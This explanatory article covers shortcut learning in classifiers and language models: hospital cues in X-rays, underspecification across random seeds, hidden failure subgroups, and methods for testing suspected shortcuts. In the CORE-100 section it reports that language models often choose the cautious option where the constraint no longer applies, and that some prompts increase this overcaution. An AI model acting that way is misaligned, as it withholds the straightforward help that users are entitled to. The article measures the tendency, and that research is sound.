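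The result affects how researchers study reasoning. A common method is to corrupt part of a chain and measure how much accuracy falls, assuming that a large fall means the corrupted step was important. Corrupting the last third of the chains lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%. After Garcia removed the line that states the answer, similar corruption lowered it only from 96% to 92%. Most of the original fall therefore came from corrupting the stated answer rather than the calculations around it.

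### Shortcuts in reasoning traces

Researchers who train their own small model can control the correlations in its training data, as the makers of Waterbirds did. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, trained Transformers with six layers, the same type of network as a language model but much smaller, to evaluate expressions such as

add(square(double(2)), 1)

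All arithmetic keeps only the last digit of each result. For example, doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 6 (the last digit of 16), and adding 1 gives 7. One kind of model saw the whole written calculation at every step. The other, called a recursive model, saw only the subproblem it was working on and the results of any smaller subproblems within it.

Yang and colleagues describe a shortcut available to a model that sees the whole calculation, which is to copy an earlier result as the final answer. If every training expression ended by adding 0 instead of 1, for example, the result of the squaring would always equal the final answer, and a model could learn to copy it without learning to add. Given an expression that ends by adding 1, that model would answer 6 instead of 7. A model that sees only the current subproblem has less irrelevant text to exploit.

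Their theory considers an idealised learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training data. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made up of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s, and the training data contain every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings fits the data and may be shorter than a general rule for comparing the two counts, but it wrongly rejects 000111.

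Yang and colleagues prove a similar result about subproblems. If a rule fits the full calculations and is shorter than any rule that fits them using only the current subproblem, it must depend on the surrounding text. It also gets at least one subproblem right inside a training calculation but wrong when it appears alone. They also prove that a model that sees everything can represent the correct rule with little added complexity, so the failure does not come from a lack of capacity. The proof does not establish that ordinary training finds the shortest rule, although such a tendency would resemble the preference for simple features that Shah and colleagues observed in image networks.

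In the experiments, both kinds of model were almost perfect on calculations up to the training limit of 595 tokens. On calculations up to 25% longer than that, accuracy fell to 79.0% for the models that saw everything and stayed at 99.3% for the recursive ones. At 1.5 to 2 times the limit, accuracy was 14.2% and 99.6%, respectively. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%.

This is weaker evidence for shortcuts than the size of the gap suggests. A model that sees the whole calculation has to handle sequences longer than any in its training data, while the recursive model still sees mostly short ones. Transformers can fail on unfamiliar lengths for other reasons, such as positions in the text that they have never processed. The recursive model's accuracy also fell, to 76.4%, on the longest calculations, where some of its subproblems were longer than those in training.

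Hiding the surrounding text works in this task because the program that generates the expressions marks where each subproblem begins and ends. The car-wash question has no such markers. To hide the distance, someone would first have to work out that it is irrelevant to this errand, and the models tend to miss that step.

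## Why does ordinary testing miss the failure?

Developers usually report a classifier's average accuracy on a random held-out part of their data, which contains the same shortcut as the rest. If the background matches the bird in 99% of the collected pictures, a network that uses only the background scores about 99%.

Average accuracy barely reflects performance on the conflicting pictures, because they make up only 1% of the test set. Suppose a network is right on 97% of both agreeing and conflicting pictures, and an updated version is right on 98.5% of the agreeing pictures but wrong on every conflicting one. Average accuracy rises from 97% to 97.5%, so the update looks like an improvement.

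Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem, but developers can measure it only if they know what the shortcut is and have enough pictures in which it conflicts with the correct label. The skin-lesion data, for example, had no malignant lesions with a patch.

An ordinary test can also lead developers to pick the wrong model. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms search for a function's lowest value using only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale without changing that order doesn't affect their search. But it changes many of the features the models use. Tanaka and colleagues stretched the test problems at random and measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

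| Features the model uses | R², original test problems | R², stretched test problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 59, computed from the function's values | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Only those that stretching cannot change | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Computed from the rank order of the values | 0.66 | 0.66 |

The first model is the best of the three on the original problems and the worst on the stretched ones. Part of its drop may come from feature values that never occurred in training, just as an unfamiliar background can lower a bird classifier's score. But the drop still shows that the model depends on information that can't affect the right answer. It is less clear how often problems in real use differ from the training problems in this way.

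### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Labels taken from radiologists' reports recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. Zech and colleagues trained networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

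They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both combined | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

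The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set. Within each hospital, it did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. The combined AUC is higher because it also includes comparisons between images from different hospitals. Given the hospitals' pneumonia rates, in nearly three quarters of the pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other came from NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues also tested a rule that ranked each image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

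A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. But when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions on average. These are not 36 independent cues, because each region's features also depend on the area around it. Still, cropping out the marker would probably not have removed the shortcut.

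To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was inflating the score, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals combined | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
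| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external scores were almost the same. The internal score rose as the rates diverged, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. The Indiana scores fell, but only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the internal test overstated accuracy, and weaker evidence that the shortcut reduced accuracy at Indiana. Of the three networks in the first comparison, the one trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score, perhaps because it had seen more varied images.

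The problem can occur even when all the data comes from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with light and dark inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

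### Equal scores, different models

In the hospital experiments, recognising the hospital raised the internal score, so training favoured it. But a test can also fail to reveal a shortcut that doesn't raise the score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Those models may behave very differently after a shift, and we can't use the test score to choose between them.

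A simple example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 4 days gives growth of 0.25 a day, and so does a β of 0.3 with a D of 20 days. Both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but in the first case the epidemic peaks with about 15% of the population infected at once, and in the second with about 53%.

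Underspecification means that the data do not determine which features a network should use, so networks trained by the same procedure may fail differently. Rational weighting should make them fail in the same way, because every well-trained network should rely on the background when the birds are blurry.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by training the same model repeatedly and changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet all had an accuracy close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, their average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

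Pixelation makes every picture harder to recognise and does not test for a particular shortcut. A more relevant experiment used BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. Each of the 100 resulting models produced scores that correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90.

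To test for a gender shortcut, D'Amour and colleagues compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man and about a woman. They then measured the correlation between a model's preference for one gender over the other and the share of women in each profession in the United States. This correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the random seed. It was only weakly related to the model's ordinary test score, with a rank correlation of 0.21 and an uncertainty range that reached down to zero. Choosing the model with the best test score would therefore have been a poor way to avoid the shortcut.

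A similar problem occurred in a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The performance of ten versions trained with different random seeds varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration (how well their stated probabilities match the actual frequency of disease) for the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration for the new one. A good result after a shift is therefore evidence only about the trained model that was tested, and developers who retrain it with a new seed need to repeat the test.

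### Accuracy on the line

Test scores often predict performance after a shift surprisingly well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. They plotted both accuracies on the probit scale, the inverse of the function Φ in the additive model. On several datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a rising straight line. The line's R² was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years.

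When models fall on the line, their ranking hardly changes after the shift, though every one of them may do worse on the new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) concludes that, where this relationship holds, developers can simply pick the model with the highest accuracy on the original source.

This is compatible with the results on random seeds, because D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose test scores were almost identical. Accuracy on new data can follow a linear trend across models with test accuracies from 50% to 95%, even if models with the same test accuracy differ widely on new data. Miller and colleagues found an extreme case in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to detect breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is equivalent to guessing, to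 95%.

The additive model of birds and backgrounds gives one explanation of when to expect a rising line. On the probit scale, its accuracy is (m + w)/s on pictures where the bird and background agree and (m − w)/s on pictures where they conflict. Here m and s are the mean and spread of the bird's contribution, and w is the background's contribution. The table starts with one network and improves its score on agreeing pictures in two ways.

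| Network | m/s | w/s | Accuracy on agreeing pictures | Accuracy on conflicting pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| Better at recognising birds | 1.5 | 1 | 99.4% | 69.1% |
| More reliant on the background | 1 | 1.5 | 99.4% | 30.9% |

The two accuracies rise together when models differ mainly in how well they recognise birds, but one rises as the other falls when models differ mainly in how much they rely on the background. Several of Miller and colleagues' new test sets were collected in much the same way as the originals, so most shortcuts probably still worked in them.

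Under more severe shifts, models that score higher on ordinary tests can score lower on the shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) re-examined published results and found this inverse pattern on three benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task with well-known shortcuts. Experiments by the same researchers on question answering, where the shifts were milder, showed the usual positive relationship.

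### When a rising line hides a falling one

Even a rising line can hide a group of examples on which better models do worse. Suppose conflicting pictures make up 5% of a new test set. The background-reliant network in the table would score 96.0% overall, compared with 95.3% for the starting network, despite being 19 points less accurate on the conflicting pictures.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in existing benchmarks. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models and recorded which of the new examples each model classified correctly. They then used gradient descent to look for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with their accuracy on the original source. They chose the subset using some of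 the models and measured the correlation on others.

The study's largest effect was in chest X-rays. The models learned from four public collections to detect any abnormality in an X-ray, and were then tested on 71,433 new images from a fifth collection, MIMIC-CXR. Across models, accuracy on the original data correlated with accuracy on the new images at 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 new images (77%), the correlation was −0.60. Models that were more accurate on the original data therefore tended to do worse on most of the new images, but must have done enough better on the remaining 23% to raise their overall accuracy.

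In a set of wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 of the 6,122 pictures. That subset contained more animals that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. On PACS, where models had to recognise objects in sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6% of the data.

Checking the result on separate models partly addresses the risk that a search through thousands of examples will find almost any pattern, since a chance pattern in one set of models should not recur in another. The pattern also held, though with a different strength, when the two sets contained different types of network. Randomly chosen subsets still showed the positive correlation, while the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty does not explain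 the result.

The results from Salaudeen and colleagues are good evidence that a positive correlation can hide large groups of failures, but weaker evidence that shortcuts cause those failures. If hospitals label X-rays by different rules, a model that learns the original rules better could do worse under the new ones without relying on any shortcut. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also make the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data negative. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the X-ray subset differed from the full set in patients' sex and race, in some conditions of the lung lining, and in how often medical devices were present, but they did not identify a cue that the models were following.

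### What an external test set can miss

Data from another hospital are a harder test than a random split, but they can contain the same shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show a tube. Zech and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Other hospitals use the same treatment, so the network could pass a test on their data and still miss collapsed lungs in newly arrived emergency patients who don't yet have a tube.

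A low external score does not prove that a network relies on a shortcut, either. At Mount Sinai, most of the X-rays came from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. The labels also differed, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. A network that uses only the lungs in each image can still lose accuracy because the disease looks different in the new patients or because the new labels follow another rule.

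These differences can also raise the external score. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model trained on all available images with unreliable labels, then tested externally on clear cases that a physician selected and labelled by hand. Such a model might do better on the external test than on the internal one. If it also relied on a shortcut that failed at the new hospital, the easier cases could offset the loss and make the two scores match.

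## How do you test for a shortcut you suspect?

If you suspect that a network detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, you can test it directly with X-rays that show a collapsed lung without a tube and X-rays that show a tube without a collapsed lung. Tests for shortcuts differ in how much work they take and how much they can prove, and the easiest doesn't involve the network.

### Counting and scoring by group

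The first step is to count the training examples for each combination of suspected cue and label, as in the Waterbirds table of four groups. These counts show how strongly the cue correlates with the label and how many conflicting examples the network could have learned from. They also reveal empty groups, such as malignant skin lesions with a coloured patch.

The share of examples in which the cue and the label agree can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If 10% of comments are toxic and 10% mention a religion, the cue and the label agree in 82% of comments even if the two are unrelated. A correlation coefficient corrects for this. The most common one, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, is Pearson's. It is 0 in the comments example if the cue and the label are unrelated, and 0.87 for bird and background in the Waterbirds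 training set.

A correlation in the data shows only that a shortcut is available. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues found signs of a shortcut where the correlation was weak, in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). Patients with fluid around the lungs were on average only three years older than other patients, yet the fairness of the networks' errors depended partly on how much the networks had learned about age. In a classifier of skin conditions, acne patients were 18.6 years younger than the rest, but the same test did not detect a shortcut.

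The next step is to measure accuracy for each combination of label and cue, and then compare groups with the same label, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A shortcut should raise accuracy where the cue agrees with the label and lower it where they conflict. If accuracy on waterbirds is equally low against both backgrounds, the network may simply favour the answer "landbird".

Group scores still can't prove that the cue causes the errors, because examples where the cue conflicts with the label may be harder for another reason. In natural photographs, for instance, waterbirds on land might be farther from the camera.

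### How many examples are enough?

Suppose a network makes no errors on 60 conflicting examples. If its true error rate were p, the probability of 60 correct answers in a row would be

(1 − p)⁶⁰

The chance of a perfect score falls to 5% when the error rate p is 4.9%, so a model with an error rate of almost 5% could still get every example right. The rule of three approximates this calculation. After n examples without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

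When the model makes some errors, the usual 95% interval is the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 × √(accuracy × error rate / n). With 40 of 50 correct, the interval is 80% plus or minus 11 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be 70% or 90%.

| Conflicting examples | Upper limit on error rate after no errors | Margin around an accuracy of 80% | Random examples needed if 5% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
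| 20 | 13.9% | ±17.5 points | 400 |
| 50 | 5.8% | ±11.1 points | 1,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | ±10.1 points | 1,200 |
| 100 | 3.0% | ±7.8 points | 2,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | ±5.0 points | 5,000 |

The last column gives averages, so to be 95% sure of getting at least 60 conflicting examples, testers would need nearly 1,500 random ones. Those 60 would also be split between two groups. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so finding 60 of them at random would take about 5,100 pictures. Looking for conflicting examples on purpose, such as photographs of ducks in woods, takes much less work. The selection must not depend on which pictures the network gets wrong.

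These formulas assume independent examples. Sixty photographs of three ducks provide much less evidence than photographs of 60 different ducks, and several X-rays of one patient raise the same problem. Reporting only the lowest group score also tends to understate how accurate the network is on its worst group. If a network is 80% accurate in each of four groups and testers use 50 examples per group, the lowest of the four scores will average about 74%.

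### Removing and swapping the cue

Testers can find out whether the cue causes the errors by changing only the cue in an example. The 2026 review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* says that stronger evidence for a shortcut requires manipulating the cue, breaking its link with the label, or comparing the same biological content under different recording conditions.

The simplest manipulation is to remove the cue, as with the grey backgrounds in Waterbirds. If the network then recognises the birds it had misclassified, the backgrounds were causing those errors. But whatever replaces the cue can also affect the network's output, as the blank patch may have done in the Dominoes pictures.

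Replacing words in a question causes similar trouble. In the car-wash study, Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the purpose of the trip and compared the effects. For GPT-OSS-120B, replacing the distance had 4.5 times as much effect as replacing the purpose when they used blanks, but only half as much when they used vaguer phrases. The vaguer phrase for the distance was "not far from my home", which still implies that the car wash is close.

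Testers can therefore try several fillers and trust only the effects that appear with all of them. They can also remove an equally large part of the input that should not matter, and see how much that changes the answer.

Swapping replaces the cue with one that points to the other label, for example by moving a duck from a lake to a forest. This leaves no blank space where the cue was, but cutting and pasting may leave visible edges. The pasted object may also become a new cue, as may have happened with the patches added to malignant skin lesions.

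A control swap helps separate the effect of the suspected cue from the effect of editing the image. Suppose testers take 100 pictures of ducks on lakes that a network classifies correctly. The network gets 3 wrong when they paste the ducks onto different lakes and 31 wrong when they paste them into forests. About 28 of the errors are due to the forest, since the editing was the same in both cases.

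The swap measures the cue's effect on individual pictures, but how many errors the model makes in use also depends on how often the cue conflicts with the label. If the 28% applied to all birds, the cue would add 1.4 percentage points of error when it conflicts with the label in 5% of pictures, and 14 points when it conflicts in half of them.

### The cue alone, and at different strengths

Another test is to keep only the part of the input that may contain the cue. For sentence-pair datasets such as MultiNLI, researchers train a new classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, called the hypothesis. The correct label usually depends on the first sentence too, so with three equally common labels the classifier should be right about a third of the time. A much higher score means that the hypotheses contain cues to the label, such as the word "never" in contradictions.

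This hypothesis-only test reveals a shortcut in the dataset, but a model trained on the full pairs may not use it. The score is still a useful baseline, like the score of the hospital-only rule in the pneumonia study.

Testers can check an existing model by showing it the suspected cue alone, such as a forest without a bird. If the model reliably answers "landbird", it has learned to associate forests with landbirds, although it may still rely on the bird when one is present. A score near chance does not rule out a shortcut, because two cues may predict the label only in combination, like the two inputs of an XOR, and testing either one alone would miss that.

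A sweep varies the cue's strength in steps, whereas removal and swapping compare only two or three versions of an input. For birds, testers could fade the background from plain grey to full forest and plot the margin at each step. If the line is flat, the background has no effect. If it falls but stays above zero, the background matters but does not change the answer. If it crosses zero, the crossing point shows how strong the background has to be to change the answer. Where the cue is sometimes relevant, as with distance and car washes, testers also need a curve for a case in which following the cue is correct.

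Not every sweep is informative. Li and colleagues varied the time someone would save by moving a very heavy object alone, but they could not interpret the result because the models' preferred answer in the comparison case never changed. In another sweep, they gave a nearby shop increasingly car-related names and asked about a tyre repair. The most car-related names described a petrol station with a car care centre, which might repair tyres, so the supposedly wrong answer could have been right.

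Researchers can also vary the correlation in the training data and retrain the model each time. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) does this with medical and artificial images, then tests on data in which the correlation is reversed. On artificial digits, methods for reducing shortcuts helped substantially only when the shortcut and the label occurred together in more than 85% of cases. On eye scans, improvements began at around 90–93% and were largest at 98%. This suggests that models trained without these methods relied much more on the shortcut at the highest correlations, so a reassuring result from a moderately skewed training set may not hold for a more skewed one.

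### Scoring pairs of questions

A test set that contains only conflicting examples can itself have a shortcut. If every forest picture in it shows a waterbird, a network that answers "waterbird" whenever it detects trees will get a perfect score. A language model test that contains only questions like the car-wash one has the same problem, because a model that always recommends driving gets them all right.

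Li and colleagues built CORE-100 to prevent this. It has 100 scenarios, each with two versions that differ in one fact. In the active version, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting option, while in the removed version that option is fine. One scenario removes the constraint by changing "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. This is the reverse of a swap test because the cue stays the same while the core feature changes.

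Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, in the active version, and p_R the probability that it does so in the removed version. Selectivity is

S = p_A − p_R

A model that always responds to the constraint has a selectivity of 1. A model that ignores it has a selectivity of 0, whether it always chooses the cautious option or never does. To put selectivity on the same scale as accuracy, Li and colleagues average the accuracy on the two versions:

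paired accuracy = ½ × (p_A + 1 − p_R) = (1 + S)/2

A one-sided test uses only the active questions, so it reports p_A. Subtracting the paired accuracy from p_A gives

p_A − paired accuracy = ½ × (p_R − (1 − p_A))

Here p_R is how often the model applies the constraint when it should not (over-application), and 1 − p_A is how often it fails to apply the constraint when it should (under-application). One-sided accuracy therefore exceeds the paired score by half the difference between over-application and under-application.

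GPT-5.4 applied the constraint in 92% of the questions where it was active (p_A = 0.92) and in 31% of those where it had been removed (p_R = 0.31). This gives a selectivity of 0.61 and a paired accuracy of about 0.81. Testing only the active questions would have overstated its accuracy by about 0.11.

| Model or group | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
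| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

One-sided accuracy overstated the performance of all ten models that Li and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first by that measure, with a perfect score, but fourth in the paired ranking. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the cautious option in both versions.

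Such results depend on the two versions having different correct answers. Li and colleagues started with 141 candidate scenarios and had five of 22 trained annotators judge each version. No annotator saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five annotators agreed on the answer, the average ratings for confidence and natural wording were adequate, and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They finalized the scenarios before collecting any model's answers. The human selectivity in the table is probably too high, because they used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep.

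They also controlled for the effect of extra words. One version of each scenario states the constraint, and another adds an irrelevant clause of similar length. In the couch scenario, for example, the first says the couch is far too heavy to carry, and the second mentions its fabric cover. The irrelevant clauses hardly changed accuracy. Stating the constraint helped most in the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 16 points higher with the constraint stated than with the irrelevant clause.

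### Do prompts that help on one test help on pairs?

A prompt that makes a model more cautious in general can raise its accuracy on questions where a constraint applies without making it better at telling when the constraint applies. Li and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to list the conditions needed for the goal before answering. On the Heuristic Override Benchmark, the prompt raised the share of constraint-applies questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 71.8% to 82.4%. On CORE-100, it left p_A almost unchanged and raised p_R by 0.049, so selectivity fell by 0.044.

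The prompt had also improved GPT-5.4's score on the earlier benchmark's questions that had no constraint, so general caution can't explain that gain. The two benchmarks differ in format, grading and how closely their questions match, and Li and colleagues do not attribute the disagreement to any one of these differences. The CORE-100 result does show that the earlier gain did not carry over to carefully matched pairs.

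A clearer example of excessive caution came from a prompt that told models to imagine the most important resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's p_A hardly changed, but its p_R rose by 0.31, which cut its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test that measured only p_A would have missed almost all of this drop.

The grading can cause the same error. Li and colleagues had another language model grade answers to both versions and gave it the constraint from the active version. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed version as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all of them correctly.

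### Varying what the network encodes

Editing a patient's age in an X-ray is much harder than replacing a background. Age can also be a legitimate clue, since it affects the risk of many diseases. Brown and colleagues therefore developed shortcut testing, which varies how strongly a network encodes an attribute and measures whether the network's errors change.

Brown and colleagues trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and added a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features. Multiplying the age output's gradient by a positive number makes the shared features encode age more strongly, and a negative multiplier makes them encode it less. They trained 125 networks, using 25 multipliers with five random seeds each.

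For each network, the researchers froze the internal features and fitted a linear predictor of age to measure how strongly the network encoded age. They also measured how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. If these rates change more with age in networks that encode age more strongly, the encoding is probably affecting the diagnoses. The researchers counted this as a shortcut only if the encoding made error rates differ more across ages without considerably improving performance.

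| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Rank correlation between age error and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Skewed on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced by age | about 0 | 0.116 | 0.218 |

The correlations are negative because a larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding. Skewing the data strengthened the relationship, and balancing the data left no detectable effect. Overall performance was about the same for the original and balanced data (AUC 0.88) and slightly higher for the skewed data (0.90).

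The experiment also shows why decoding an attribute from a network can't establish that the network uses it as a shortcut. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on skewed data.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether race acted as a shortcut in detecting an enlarged heart. Networks that encoded race more strongly tended to have error rates that differed more between racial groups (correlation 0.469). Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the test also produced possible replacements for it.

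The acne result is less convincing. The test did not detect a shortcut, but that is weak evidence that none existed, because the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.075), not far from the −0.224 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Brown and colleagues say their method shows only whether a shortcut is statistically present, not how strong it is. The method also needs records of the attribute, a wide range of encoding strengths and enough patients to estimate fairness reliably. Removing age information may also damage other features, which would change the errors even if the model was not using age as a shortcut.

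### Follow-up studies in medicine

A variant that needs less compute removes information from a finished network's internal features instead of training 125 networks. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, erased the age, sex and race information that a linear classifier could read from chest X-ray features, then trained small classifiers on what remained. They measured how much more often the classifiers called sick patients healthy among those under 40 than in the largest age group. Erasure shrank this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with features from the network BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 points with features from another, RAD-DINO. The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02.

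So the gap depended partly on the erased information. Age may not be the only cause, because Askari and Golnari erased all three attributes together. The erasure was also incomplete, because a nonlinear classifier could still recover sex from the RAD-DINO features almost perfectly. A gap that remains after linear erasure could therefore come from demographic information.

In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) retrained networks to test whether they recognise a hospital instead of a disease. The task was to distinguish two types of lung cancer in tissue images. A network trained without any images from one hospital misclassified 48 of that hospital's 256 images of the first type. They then added that hospital's images of the second type only to the training data, and the new network misclassified 198 of the same 256.

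We would expect this if the network had learned to treat the hospital's staining or scanning as a sign of the second type. However, adding images of only one type also made that type more common in the training data, which could lead the network to favour it on images from any hospital. Testing on images from the other hospitals would help to separate the two explanations, but the test set contained only images from this one. The size of the effect also varied. In one setup, Kheiri and colleagues' score for the effect, which can reach 2, averaged 1.01 when they left out one cancer type and 0.13 when they left out the other.

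Methods that need no retraining are easier to apply but give weaker evidence. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) presents one that uses an existing model's pixel-level explanations, and describes its evidence as correlational. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) combined more than 20 detection methods in one software package and tested 12 of them on artificial features with and without a shortcut. Three of the 12 gave a false alarm every time there was no shortcut. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree eliminated the false alarms, but four never detected even the strongest shortcut, so detection required at least seven of the other eight to agree. Any test for a shortcut also needs to be tried on a case where the shortcut is known to be absent.

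### A release decision

Suppose a hospital group has a classifier that detects tumours in tissue slides. Its cancer centre uses scanner A and its screening clinic uses scanner B. In the training data, 95% of the slides with a tumour came from scanner A and 95% of those without came from scanner B. The developers suspect that the classifier recognises the scanner.

Before testing, they decide to release it only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is at least 85% in all four groups. They collect 200 new slides per group, each from a different patient, so the rule requires at least 180 correct answers in each group. For intervals near 100%, they use the Wilson method, because the simple formula can give limits above 100%.

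| Group | Scanner and label | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy | 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, scanner A | agree | 194 | 97.0% | 93.6–98.6% | yes |
| Tumour, scanner B | conflict | 164 | 82.0% | 76.1–86.7% | no |
| No tumour, scanner A | conflict | 183 | 91.5% | 86.8–94.6% | yes |
| No tumour, scanner B | agree | 197 | 98.5% | 95.7–99.5% | yes |

If a fifth of all slides contain tumours, these results imply an average accuracy of 97.8% on the training mix. Tumour slides from scanner B make up only 1% of that mix, so the model's low accuracy on them hardly affects the average. Finding 200 of them by random sampling would have taken about 20,000 slides.

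The developers don't release the classifier. Its true accuracy for tumours on scanner B might be acceptable, since the interval extends above 85%, but the rule requires evidence that it is. If they hadn't fixed the threshold beforehand, they might have settled for 80% after seeing the 82%.

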